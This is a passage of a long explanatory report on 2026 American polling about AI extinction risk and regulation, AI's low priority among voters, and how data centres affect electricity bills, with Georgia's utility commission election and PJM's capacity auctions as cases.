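Even if the 73% who were concerned about human survival included everyone who chose autonomous agents, at least 40% of adults (73 minus 33) were concerned about survival but did not consider autonomous AI the greater danger. They could agree with the industry's critics that AI is dangerous but disagree about why. Some may have been imagining a government that starts a war with AI weapons, or a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a disease.

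Quinnipiac made people choose between two worries, so its 33% leaves out anyone who fears autonomous AI but fears the other option more. CBS News asked about AI acting on its own and reported that most Americans worried about it. The two results are therefore compatible.

The distinction also affects policy, because rules about who may use a powerful model could reduce misuse but would do little about a model that acts against its own developers. Slowing development could help with both dangers by allowing more time for tests, which may partly explain why slowing down attracts so much more support than any single account of the danger.

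### What people want done

Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. The most popular was to slow down, with 47%. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, so 77% in total wanted companies to slow down or stop. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

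Public First's poll for Politico offered only two options. 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. People who would have preferred to slow development had to choose one of these or give no answer, and about a fifth of the sample gave none. The lack of a middle option probably explains most of the difference between the 48% for a pause and Quinnipiac's 30% for a stop. Quinnipiac's option to stop was also conditional, so the people who chose it were not asking for a permanent ban. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

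Harris voters backed a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for carrying on. On this evidence, a politician could support slower development without offending most voters in either party, but a Republican who proposed a complete halt would take a larger risk than a Democrat.

Support for oversight was even higher. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Most respondents (74%) thought it very important that the United States establish guardrails for AI systems, and another 17% thought it somewhat important. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten people in AP-NORC's poll wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and just as many wanted it to protect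 American workers.

Support for AI safety depends on the trade-off a pollster names. Quinnipiac asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of AI innovation mattered more, and safety won by 81% to 14%, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Public First asked about making AI safer even if that meant falling behind other countries. Sputnik reports that only 43% found this acceptable, while 37% would take the risk for the sake of American leadership. Safety's lead was 67 points in the Quinnipiac poll and 6 in the Public First poll. Losing to a foreign rival seems to trouble people much more than losing a place at the forefront of innovation, and Trump's argument about China appeals to that worry.

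Even so, when AP-NORC asked how important several aims were for the government's handling of AI, people rated competing with China below human control. Eight in ten called human control extremely or very important, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. But people could call every aim important, whereas Public First made them give something up, so its question is the better test of what they would accept.

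Few Americans want to leave these decisions to the companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. In Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These results are compatible, because a chief executive who sincerely believes that a product might kill everyone and keeps building it gives people a reason for distrust.

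Politicians did little better. About four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle the issue, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's performance on it. A month before the midterms, neither party had a clear advantage on AI, even though Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. That preference may not decide their votes if they care more about prices.

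### Do people mean it?

Critics of such polls argue that people are being agreeable. Most have rarely thought about human extinction, so when a stranger asks whether they are concerned about it, "somewhat concerned" is a polite and responsible reply that commits them to nothing. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the habit of accepting whatever a question proposes, which is strongest when people know little about the subject.

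Some of the evidence supports the critics. In March 2026, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, according to the American news site Texas Scorecard (2026). Six months later, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. One would expect many more people to worry about a technology's ordinary effects than about human extinction, so the small difference suggests that Quinnipiac was partly measuring general unease. In 2023, a quarter of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, which supports the same interpretation.

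Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) quotes the pollster Shaw, who calls attitudes to AI's usefulness and regulation "fluid". In the same poll, 79% of voters felt they controlled technology and 20% felt it controlled them. This supports the critics less than it seems to, because people can feel in control of their phones and still fear an AI that nobody has built yet.

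People do tell threats apart when the wording is definite, which is the best reply to the claim that they are merely being agreeable. In early 2026, YouGov found that 84% of respondents were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy and 76% about government surveillance, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race. Merely agreeable respondents would have given similar answers to all four questions. Agreeableness also doesn't easily explain why concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but did not rise among conservatives.

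Acquiescence is an even less likely explanation for the views on policy. It mostly inflates support when people can say yes to a proposal, as they could to independent safety standards. It doesn't obviously favour either side when people must choose between two aims, and respondents still chose safety over innovation by 81% to 14%. In YouGov's wording experiment of April 2023, support for a six-month pause also held up among people who read the critics' arguments.

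The critics are therefore more persuasive about the level of fear than about the demand for regulation. Changes in wording can move the share who fear extinction by 20 points or more, and many of those people may never have considered it before the interview. Support for slowing down and for outside checks appeared in several polls with different questions and samples. It weakened only when Public First mentioned falling behind other countries, the objection opponents of regulation are most likely to raise in a campaign.

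## The Argument's 2026 poll: voters who expect extinction but rank AI low

*The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but that only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two issues.

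In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 7% of that group ranked AI highly as an issue. Among the 73% who did not call extinction likely, between 5% and 6% ranked it highly. Expecting extinction therefore made voters hardly more likely to treat AI as a leading issue, and rounding alone could account for the difference. About two-thirds of the 6% of voters who ranked AI highly did not call extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or something else in mind.

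The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" overstates the result. Respondents could pick only two issues, so a voter who ranks AI third looks the same as one who ranks it last. But other polls from the same weeks confirm that AI ranked low. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters, 1% called AI the biggest issue facing the country and 3% the second biggest, while a combined 46% put the cost of living first or second. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) let people name the most important issue in their own words. Too few named AI for it to get its own category, although climate change got one with 1%.

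AI looks far more important when pollsters ask about it alone. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs.

### Why they put other issues first

Many people who say they expect extinction may not hold that belief firmly, as critics of such polls argue. That would explain why expecting extinction made so little difference to how people ranked AI. But people also give low priority to threats they have heard about for decades. In 2023, 52% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about climate change ending the human race, yet climate was the top issue for only 1% in the Napolitan survey. The gap between fear and priority also exists for climate change, so weak belief is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

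Voters may also rank AI low because they expect the danger to be far off. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, more than twice as many adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. A voter who expects the danger in 2060 can reasonably choose a member of Congress, who serves for two years, based on other issues. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, made a related argument, that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. They noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, and that the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Two industries are weak evidence, particularly since people associated factories with robots long before they worried about AI.

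A third explanation, that voters think politicians can do nothing, has less support. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters, who chose between pairs of policies on 10 and 11 June. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. Even the ban beat no regulation, by 63% to 17%. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but its results agree with the September polls. People who thought the problem hopeless would have little reason to prefer one policy so strongly. Respondents could still doubt that Congress will act, or that any law would restrain a superintelligence, but the survey did not test either doubt.

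Voters may also have no party to reward. Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rivals to handle it, as Democrats have long owned health care. In March 2026 neither party owned data centres. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which Blue Rose Research prepared for a climate coalition, asked whom people trusted to protect communities from the harm data centres might do. Democrats in the respondent's state scored 50% and Republicans 49%. Governors scored 66%, Democrats in Congress 48% and Republicans in Congress 43%. States and towns can settle questions about data centres, but extinction risk would need national or international rules, and so depends on national politicians, who scored lower.

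By November the Democrats seem to have gained an advantage on data centres. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, put them 21 points ahead on the issue among voters in battleground contests. However, the Democrats won widely that year, and voters who have just backed a party tend to credit it on many issues. The result also does not show which party these voters would trust to prevent extinction.

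Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April and found that 93% expected the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms. Only 6% expected the same of AI and data centres, with almost no difference between the parties. If staff advise their candidates accordingly, voters will hear little about AI from either party and have less reason to rank it highly, which will confirm the staff's judgement.

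None of the pollsters asked people who expected extinction why they ranked other issues higher, so the polls cannot fully separate these explanations. The distance of the threat and competition from more immediate problems fit the evidence best. Both explanations would also apply to climate change, and both allow that people's fears are sincere.

### The comparison with abortion

Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that protected a right to abortion throughout the United States, would be unpopular. But how much it would damage Republicans in the 2022 midterms became clear only after the court overturned it that June. Jain expects opinion on AI to move in the same way once people experience some of the harm they now consider only in theory. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI salient.

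The comparison holds best for harms that arrive in stages. If AI put millions of people out of work, they would know what had happened to them and could vote on it at the next election. A serious accident caused by AI might have a similar effect. In both cases, a poll taken beforehand would measure opinions about a hypothetical event and could badly underestimate the reaction to a real one.

The comparison with abortion is much weaker for extinction, because no voters would be left to react. Fear of extinction could become salient only through an earlier warning, and people would have to accept that the warning was connected to extinction. Abortion also gave voters a clear target, because a Republican president had appointed three of the justices who overturned *Roe*. After an AI accident, they might blame the developer, the company using the system, the president or nobody in particular.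 The warnings from AI researchers in September 2026 were not a comparable test, because they changed nothing in most people's lives.

Polls about what people would want after such a crisis have a similar weakness. Voters told *The Argument* that they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused widespread problems. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that they had not thought through the details, such as whether a basic income would be $15,000 or $50,000 a year. Jain was just as cautious about elections, saying that anyone who claimed to know AI's political implications was lying.

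### Whether AI mattered more by November

In March, before *The Argument*'s poll, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance but was rising faster than any other. By the autumn, pollsters were asking about AI much more often, though usually in connection with data centres. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports two of these polls. AP-NORC let 1,119 adults name as many important issues as they liked, and Gallup asked registered voters to rate each issue separately.

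On election day, the Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The survey, formerly AP VoteCast, is now called the AP Voter Poll. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. Both the AP survey and the exit poll for NBC News also asked how much particular issues had affected people's votes. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, compared the answers with those from a late-October TrueDot poll of 1,952 registered voters, which OpenAI paid for.

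| Date (2026) | Poll | What people said about AI or data centres | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% | – |
| 11–14 June | Echelon Insights | AI is the biggest or second biggest issue | 4% | Cost of living: 46% |
| 8–12 October | AP-NORC | AI is among the most important issues for my vote | 35% | Economy: 85% |
| 1–19 October | Gallup | Data-centre construction is extremely important to my vote | 30% | Iran: 47% |
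| October | NBC News | AI data centres are the most important issue | 3% | – |
| 29 October | TrueDot | Data centres are the most important issue in my vote | 3% | – |
| 3 November | AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial to my vote | About 25% | Cost of living: about 50% |
| 3 November | NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% | Cost of living: 89% |

In October, people could call every issue important, so the figures of 30% and 35% do not show a fivefold or sixfold rise since June. When they had to pick one issue, 3% chose AI data centres. That may be a small rise from the 1% who chose AI in June, but different companies ran the polls and asked about slightly different things.

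The exit poll's 56% combines the 23% who called AI and data centres crucial, close to the AP figure, with the 33% who called them a major factor. Lundry describes a TrueDot experiment in which question wording raised such a total. TrueDot split its sample in half at random and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but random assignment means that the 24-point difference came from the questions.

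The Associated Press concluded that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, in a report ABC News published as *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued for a larger effect, because 3% was a big change from 2024, when nobody would have named data centres as their top issue. Voters worried about data centres mainly because of electricity prices, so many of those who named the cost of living could have been thinking partly of data centres. This is plausible for some of them, but people who chose the cost of living were also thinking of groceries and rent, and the polls cannot show how many would have voted differently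 if no one had built a data centre.

None of these questions separated extinction from other concerns. The closest was TrueDot's question on what worried people about data centres, to which 23% answered higher electricity bills and 15% the harms of AI. Those harms could include job losses and fraud, so probably only a small minority opposed data centres for fear of extinction. Data centres, which might raise people's bills, became a more important issue in 2026 without much help from that fear.

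### What changes people's minds

A talk can make people think extinction from AI is more likely, at least briefly. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of superintelligence. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from before and after the event.

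Respondents twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven broad ranges and the median could only move by a whole range. The average rose by only 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

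| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts comes from only two people. The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% before the talk to 28% afterwards. The low initial figure suggests that even people interested enough to attend did not hold firm views.

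The audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll. People who disliked the event may have left without answering the second survey. There was no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a sceptic or a talk on another subject, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Some people may have given higher answers because they felt that the speaker, who co-wrote the study, expected them to. The researchers acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. They did not follow people up weeks later, nor did they ask whether anyone now ranked AI higher as a political issue.

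Campaigns are more interested in that kind of effect. Blue Rose Research tested messages for candidates for governor and reported how many points of support each one added. A promise to keep decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights in human hands added 1.9 points, outperforming 95% of the messages it was compared with. A promise to protect people from AI scams and deepfakes added 1.7. Two messages attacking data centres over costs added only 0.6 each, although higher bills were people's main worry about data centres. One also attacked Donald Trump and the other praised a Democratic governor, so partisanship may have weakened them. Blue Rose does not explain how it chose who saw which message, and the differences between messages are small.

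It tested no message about extinction. A pollster could test whether such a message makes voters rank AI higher by showing it to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone to rank the issues. *The Argument*'s figures are a reason to expect a small effect, because voters who already thought extinction likely ranked AI only slightly higher than those who did not.

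## Georgia's utility commission election of 2025 and the price of electricity

In Georgia, a five-member Public Service Commission decides what Georgia Power, the state's only privately owned electric utility, may charge its 2.3 million customers. The company also needs the commission's approval to build a power station, according to WSB-TV's *Democrats claim victory in Public Service Commission races*. Few voters take much interest in the commission's elections. Turnout was a little over 1% of registered voters in the July 2025 runoff to choose a Democratic candidate for one seat, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Yet on 4 November two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated Republican commissioners by about 26 points each, in a state where Democrats usually win narrowly, if at all. They campaigned on electricity bills, and data centres came up as a reason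 to expect bills to rise.

### The result

Commissioners must live in a particular district, but the whole state votes on every seat. These are the official counts from the Georgia Secretary of State's *Contest Results Comparison* (2025), with percentages worked out from them:

| Seat | Democrat | Republican incumbent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 2 | Alicia Johnson: 980,470 (62.7%) | Tim Echols: 582,400 (37.3%) | 25.5 points |
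| District 3 | Peter Hubbard: 982,156 (62.9%) | Fitz Johnson: 578,474 (37.1%) | 25.9 points |

A lawsuit over the election process had delayed these contests, and Georgians had not voted for a commissioner in almost five years. Fitz Johnson, whom the governor appointed in 2021, had never faced the voters, Capitol Beat reported. Echols had served since 2011.

Georgians cast 1,581,077 ballots, equal to under 20% of the state's more than 8 million registered voters and about 30% of the turnout in the 2024 presidential election. Many of these voters also had a mayor or city council to elect, but only about 1% left either commission contest blank.

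Amy (2025) noted in the Associated Press report *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents* that Democrats had last won a statewide election for a state-level office in 2006. Republicans kept three of the five seats, so the two new Democratic commissioners could not lower bills without Republican votes.

### What the candidates said

The commission had approved six increases in Georgia Power's bills since 2023. *Georgia Elects Two New Public Service Commissioners*, a statement by the consumer group PowerLines, put the combined rise at 33%, or about $500 a year for an average household. This is consistent with Amy's figure of just over $175 for a typical monthly bill, since a bill that rose 33% to $175 went up by about $43 a month, or $520 a year.

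Amy attributed the increases to higher natural gas prices and to construction projects, including two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle, and did not mention data centres as a cause. Data centres mattered to the campaign because the commission was considering Georgia Power's proposals for more gas turbines to meet the demand the company expected from the centres. Hubbard, who advocates solar power, argued that the commission's course would push bills up further, which both Republicans disputed. He also accused the commissioners of "rubber-stamping" the company's plans. Alicia Johnson, a health care consultant, wants data centres to bear their own costs and contribute to clean energy, according to TIME's *Alicia Johnson* (2026). Echols had promoted data centres as good for the economy.

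The Republicans pointed to a three-year freeze in base rates that they had approved in July. Base rates exclude some charges, such as fuel, and *Georgia PSC Vote Keeps Public in the Dark About Energy Rates*, from the environmental group NRDC, warned that customers would still see several increases. Republicans also argued that the Democrats would close gas plants, add costly environmental mandates and make other customers subsidise poorer ones. Both sides argued about bills and power stations. AI extinction risk played no visible part in the campaign, and the commission has no power over what AI companies build.

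Echols conceded on election night that the Democrats had done "a good job focusing everything on that power bill". Fitz Johnson said he was certain that the Democrats' policies did not reflect the preferences of most Georgians, and promised to run against Hubbard in 2026, when the seat would be up for election again.

### How much the bills mattered

Republicans called the result a fluke because the court case had pushed the contests into an odd-numbered year, when elections in Atlanta and other cities draw Democrats to the polls and many Republicans have no other race to vote in. Early voting partly supports this explanation, since turnout lagged in Republican areas. But turnout rose sharply on election day, and the Democrats won easily among those voters too. They also carried Columbia County, a suburb of Augusta where Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris by 62% to 37% a year earlier.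 High turnout in Atlanta cannot explain that, although Democrats in the suburbs may also have been keener to vote than their Republican neighbours.

The two Democrats' shares of the vote differed by only 0.2 points. Voters evidently judged the candidates as a pair, either as Democrats or as opponents of the sitting commission, and vote counts can't separate those two motives. Amy interviewed one voter who had heard "a lot of bad things about Georgia Power" and voted to express her discontent, even though she buys her electricity from a cooperative.

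Environmental groups spent more than $3 million to elect the two Democrats because they thought the commission was too willing to let Georgia Power burn fossil fuels. But the campaign they helped fund was mostly about electricity bills. Climate change, like AI, is a top issue for few voters, and these groups made more progress by supporting candidates who talked about bills instead.

The result also put pressure on Republican commissioners. Charles Hua of PowerLines told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that any commissioner who had seen the result would want to do something about affordability, "or at least be seen as doing something".

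### Virginia and New Jersey on the same day

Democrats also won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey on 4 November, and Amy reports that the candidates in both states had debated electricity prices. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill promised to declare a state of emergency over utility costs and freeze rates. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, Abigail Spanberger said data centres should pay their fair share. American households paid 5.2% more per unit of electricity in July 2025 than a year before.

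These two results are weaker evidence about electricity bills than Georgia's, because voters choose a governor for many reasons, including schools and taxes. They do suggest that Democrats did well generally that day, which probably explains part of the margin in Georgia. Bills came up again in the 2026 governors' races.

Electricity pricing also works differently in the three states. Georgia Power owns most of the power stations that supply it, and the commission regulates the whole business. Virginia and New Jersey belong to a regional electricity market whose prices no governor controls. Data centres can affect bills under either system.

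### How a regulator sets a price

A utility like Georgia Power has no competitors for its household customers, so a commission sets its prices, which are meant to cover its costs and give its investors a reasonable profit. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University review, describes the steps in setting prices. Google's charitable arm paid for the review, which gives evidence on both sides.

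The commission first works out the rate base. This is the value of the power stations, lines and other equipment that the utility has in service, less depreciation (the value they have lost with age). It then decides what rate of return the utility may earn on that sum. Adding the running costs gives the total that the utility may collect in a year, its revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = (rate base × allowed return) + operating expenses

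The utility makes its profit on its capital investment, not on operating expenses such as fuel, maintenance and taxes, so it earns more by building more. That gives it a reason to welcome data centres and to overestimate how many power stations they will need.

Next, the commission divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories. This division partly depends on judgement, because everyone uses the same transmission lines and meters don't record whose demand made a new line necessary. Finally, the commission sets the charges, usually a fixed monthly amount plus a price per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the energy that a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour.

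Household electricity prices rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). Rivera Rivota and colleagues say that the usual methods of dividing costs among customers often shield large commercial users.

### A worked example

In this example, with invented numbers, a utility has a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8%, or $800 million a year. Its operating expenses, including depreciation, are $1.2 billion a year, so it must collect $2 billion. It sells 20 billion kWh a year. If every customer pays the same price per kWh, that price is 10 cents, and a household using 1,000 kWh a month pays $100.

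A data centre then opens and uses 5 billion kWh a year, an average of about 570 MW. Supplying it adds $200 million a year in fuel and other running costs, and requires $4 billion of new power stations and lines.

If the data centre pays the $4 billion itself, the new equipment adds nothing to the rate base, and the utility must collect $2.2 billion from sales of 25 billion kWh. The price falls to 8.8 cents and the household pays $88. At that price the data centre pays $440 million a year for its electricity, which covers the $200 million cost of supplying it and leaves $240 million towards costs that the other customers used to pay alone.

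If the utility pays for the upgrades and adds them to the rate base, it earns 8% on their $4 billion cost ($320 million) and recovers that cost over 50 years ($80 million a year). It must then collect $2.6 billion in the first year, which raises the price to 10.4 cents and the household's bill to $104.

| Case | Utility must collect | Electricity sold | Price per kWh | Household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
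| No data centre | $2.0 billion | 20 billion kWh | 10.0 cents | $100 |
| Data centre pays for its upgrades | $2.2 billion | 25 billion kWh | 8.8 cents | $88 |
| All customers share the upgrades | $2.6 billion | 25 billion kWh | 10.4 cents | $104 |
| Utility builds, data centre never opens | $2.4 billion | 20 billion kWh | 12.0 cents | $120 |

Sharing the cost can raise or lower bills, depending on whether supplying the new customer costs more or less per kWh than supplying the existing ones. If the upgrades had cost $3 billion, the price would have stayed at 10 cents, and with cheaper upgrades it would have fallen. A utility can often add a customer cheaply if it has spare capacity, but often can't if it has to build new power stations at today's prices.

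The case in the last row worries regulators most. Economists call equipment that nobody needs any more a stranded asset, and customers can keep paying for it for decades.

### Georgia's decision of December 2025

On 19 December 2025, days before Hubbard and Alicia Johnson took office, Georgia's commission ruled on Georgia Power's request for 9,885 MW of new capacity, mostly to serve data centres, not all of which were certain to be built. The commission's staff had at first recommended approving only about 3,000 MW, with more to follow if data centres made firm commitments, according to NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*.

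The Georgia Public Service Commission approved all of it unanimously. It announced that Georgia Power would in return provide a financial backstop if the new demand failed to appear, and that the arrangement would put $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on the bill of a household using 1,000 kWh. This is a milder form of the table's second row. Bills could still rise, because fuel or storm repairs could add more than $8.50. The protection also depends on the backstop's terms, since a power station may outlast a data centre's contract by decades.

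Earlier in 2025, before voters removed two of them, the Republican commissioners had already let Georgia Power charge data centres for the infrastructure it builds to serve them. Even Echols, as he was leaving office, said that data centres might need to take the financial risk of further construction themselves after 2031.

### Growing demand and smaller price rises

Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster-growing electricity demand tended to have smaller price rises, and in some cases prices fell after inflation. This suggests that data centres do not always raise prices. Most spending on the grid went on replacing old equipment, which utilities had to do anyway, and growing sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the consultancy E3, notes that Lawrence Berkeley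 National Laboratory (LBNL), a federal research centre, found much the same pattern everywhere except in PJM, the market that includes Virginia and New Jersey.

The pattern is real, but it doesn't prove that data centres lower bills. Companies that use a lot of electricity look for places where it is cheap and plentiful, so low prices may have attracted the growth. Some of the steepest price increases also had unrelated causes. In California, wildfire costs add roughly 4 cents per kWh, and households with solar panels buy less from the grid, which leaves others to pay more of its fixed costs. Including California in the comparison will therefore make growing demand look more beneficial than it is.

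Comparing the same place before and after a data centre arrives avoids some of these problems. According to E3, a Georgia Tech working paper did this for a number of American counties and found a small average increase in electricity rates after the first data centre opened. E3 says more research is needed, particularly on today's large clusters. Older data centres were much smaller than those now under construction, so even a sound estimate of their effect may not apply to the new ones.

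By contrast, Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study which concluded that very large data centres in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi would either have no effect on other customers' rates up to 2030 or pay more than it cost to serve them. The surplus for a typical 100 MW centre was about $3.4 million in 2025. Divided among as many customers as Georgia Power has, that would be about $1.50 each a year, though a utility with thousands of megawatts of data centres could pass on much more. The surplus also depends on regulators making data centres pay in advance for their own grid upgrades, which they don't always do. Another analysis in the review found that customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects to connect data centres.

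Average American electricity prices rose by 2.6% after inflation in 2025, according to LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026, updated in July). That accounts for nearly all of the 3% real increase since 2019. Real prices also rose in Virginia and Texas, where they had been falling. One year is too little to show that the old pattern has ended, but both states have a large and growing data centre industry.

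### PJM's capacity auctions

The strongest evidence that data centres raise bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Besides buying electricity, PJM pays power stations to promise to be available in a future year. It normally buys this capacity at auction three years ahead. Suppliers say how much they would accept, PJM takes the cheapest offers until it has enough to meet its forecast of demand, and every successful supplier gets the same price. When supply is short, a modest increase in the forecast can therefore raise the price of all capacity, including what customers would have needed without data centres.

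That is what happened. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) gives the price of one megawatt of capacity for one day in five successive auctions:

| Year of supply, from 1 June | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

The last three prices would have been higher without a temporary cap. The ninefold rise in the second row took effect in June 2025. Bills in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland rose significantly that summer, a few months before New Jersey elected its governor.

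Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for an estimated $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total cost of the latest auction (38%) and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion for the last four (46%). These percentages are much larger than data centres' share of the capacity because they include the higher price that everyone else pays. The estimates may be somewhat too high, since without data centres some old power stations might have closed, leaving supply tighter than the monitor assumes. Some customers also don't pay the auction price, because their utilities supply their own capacity or buy it under separate contracts, according to Power Magazine.

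Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres in the December 2025 auction, including about $6.2 billion for unbuilt ones that might be running by the 2027/28 supply year. If some never open, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed, much as in the last row of the worked example.

High prices are supposed to attract new power stations, which should eventually bring the price down, but few have come so far. Only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity won a place in the latest auction, less than a single very large data centre may need. A company can build a data centre in one to two years, while connecting a new power station to the grid takes about five on average.

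Capacity is only part of the wholesale price, which is what utilities pay before they add the cost of local wires and their own overheads. PJM's wholesale price averaged $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up 46% from $79.57 a year earlier (Utility Dive, 2026). *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the monitor's estimate that data centres account for 9% of wholesale costs in 2026 so far. For a household using 1,000 kWh a month, 9% of the 2026 price is about $10.50 a month. Even if data centres had added nothing the year before, this would explain less than a third of the $37 increase. The true share may be larger if the 9% leaves out some of data centres' effect on the price of energy itself.

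By a rough calculation from Monitoring Analytics (2026) slides, energy costs account for about three-fifths of the increase in the first half of the year and capacity costs for about a third. Capacity costs had tripled, but from a low base. Energy costs, which depend heavily on the price of natural gas, rose by 48% and were a much bigger part of the total. Monitoring Analytics says that data centres did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs.

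Data centres have raised bills in PJM, probably by several dollars a month for a typical household, though other costs rose by more. Outside PJM, their average effect on bills has been small so far and could be an increase or a decrease. Georgia voters who blamed data centres for the 2023–2025 increases were mostly wrong about the cause, but they had good reason to worry about who would pay for the next power stations.

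### Making data centres pay

By 2026 hardly anyone defended making households pay for data centres. In March seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. Bowring thinks they can't keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction at the same price. He wants data centres to contract for their own power stations or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. The households' auction would no longer depend on guesses about how many data centres will open.

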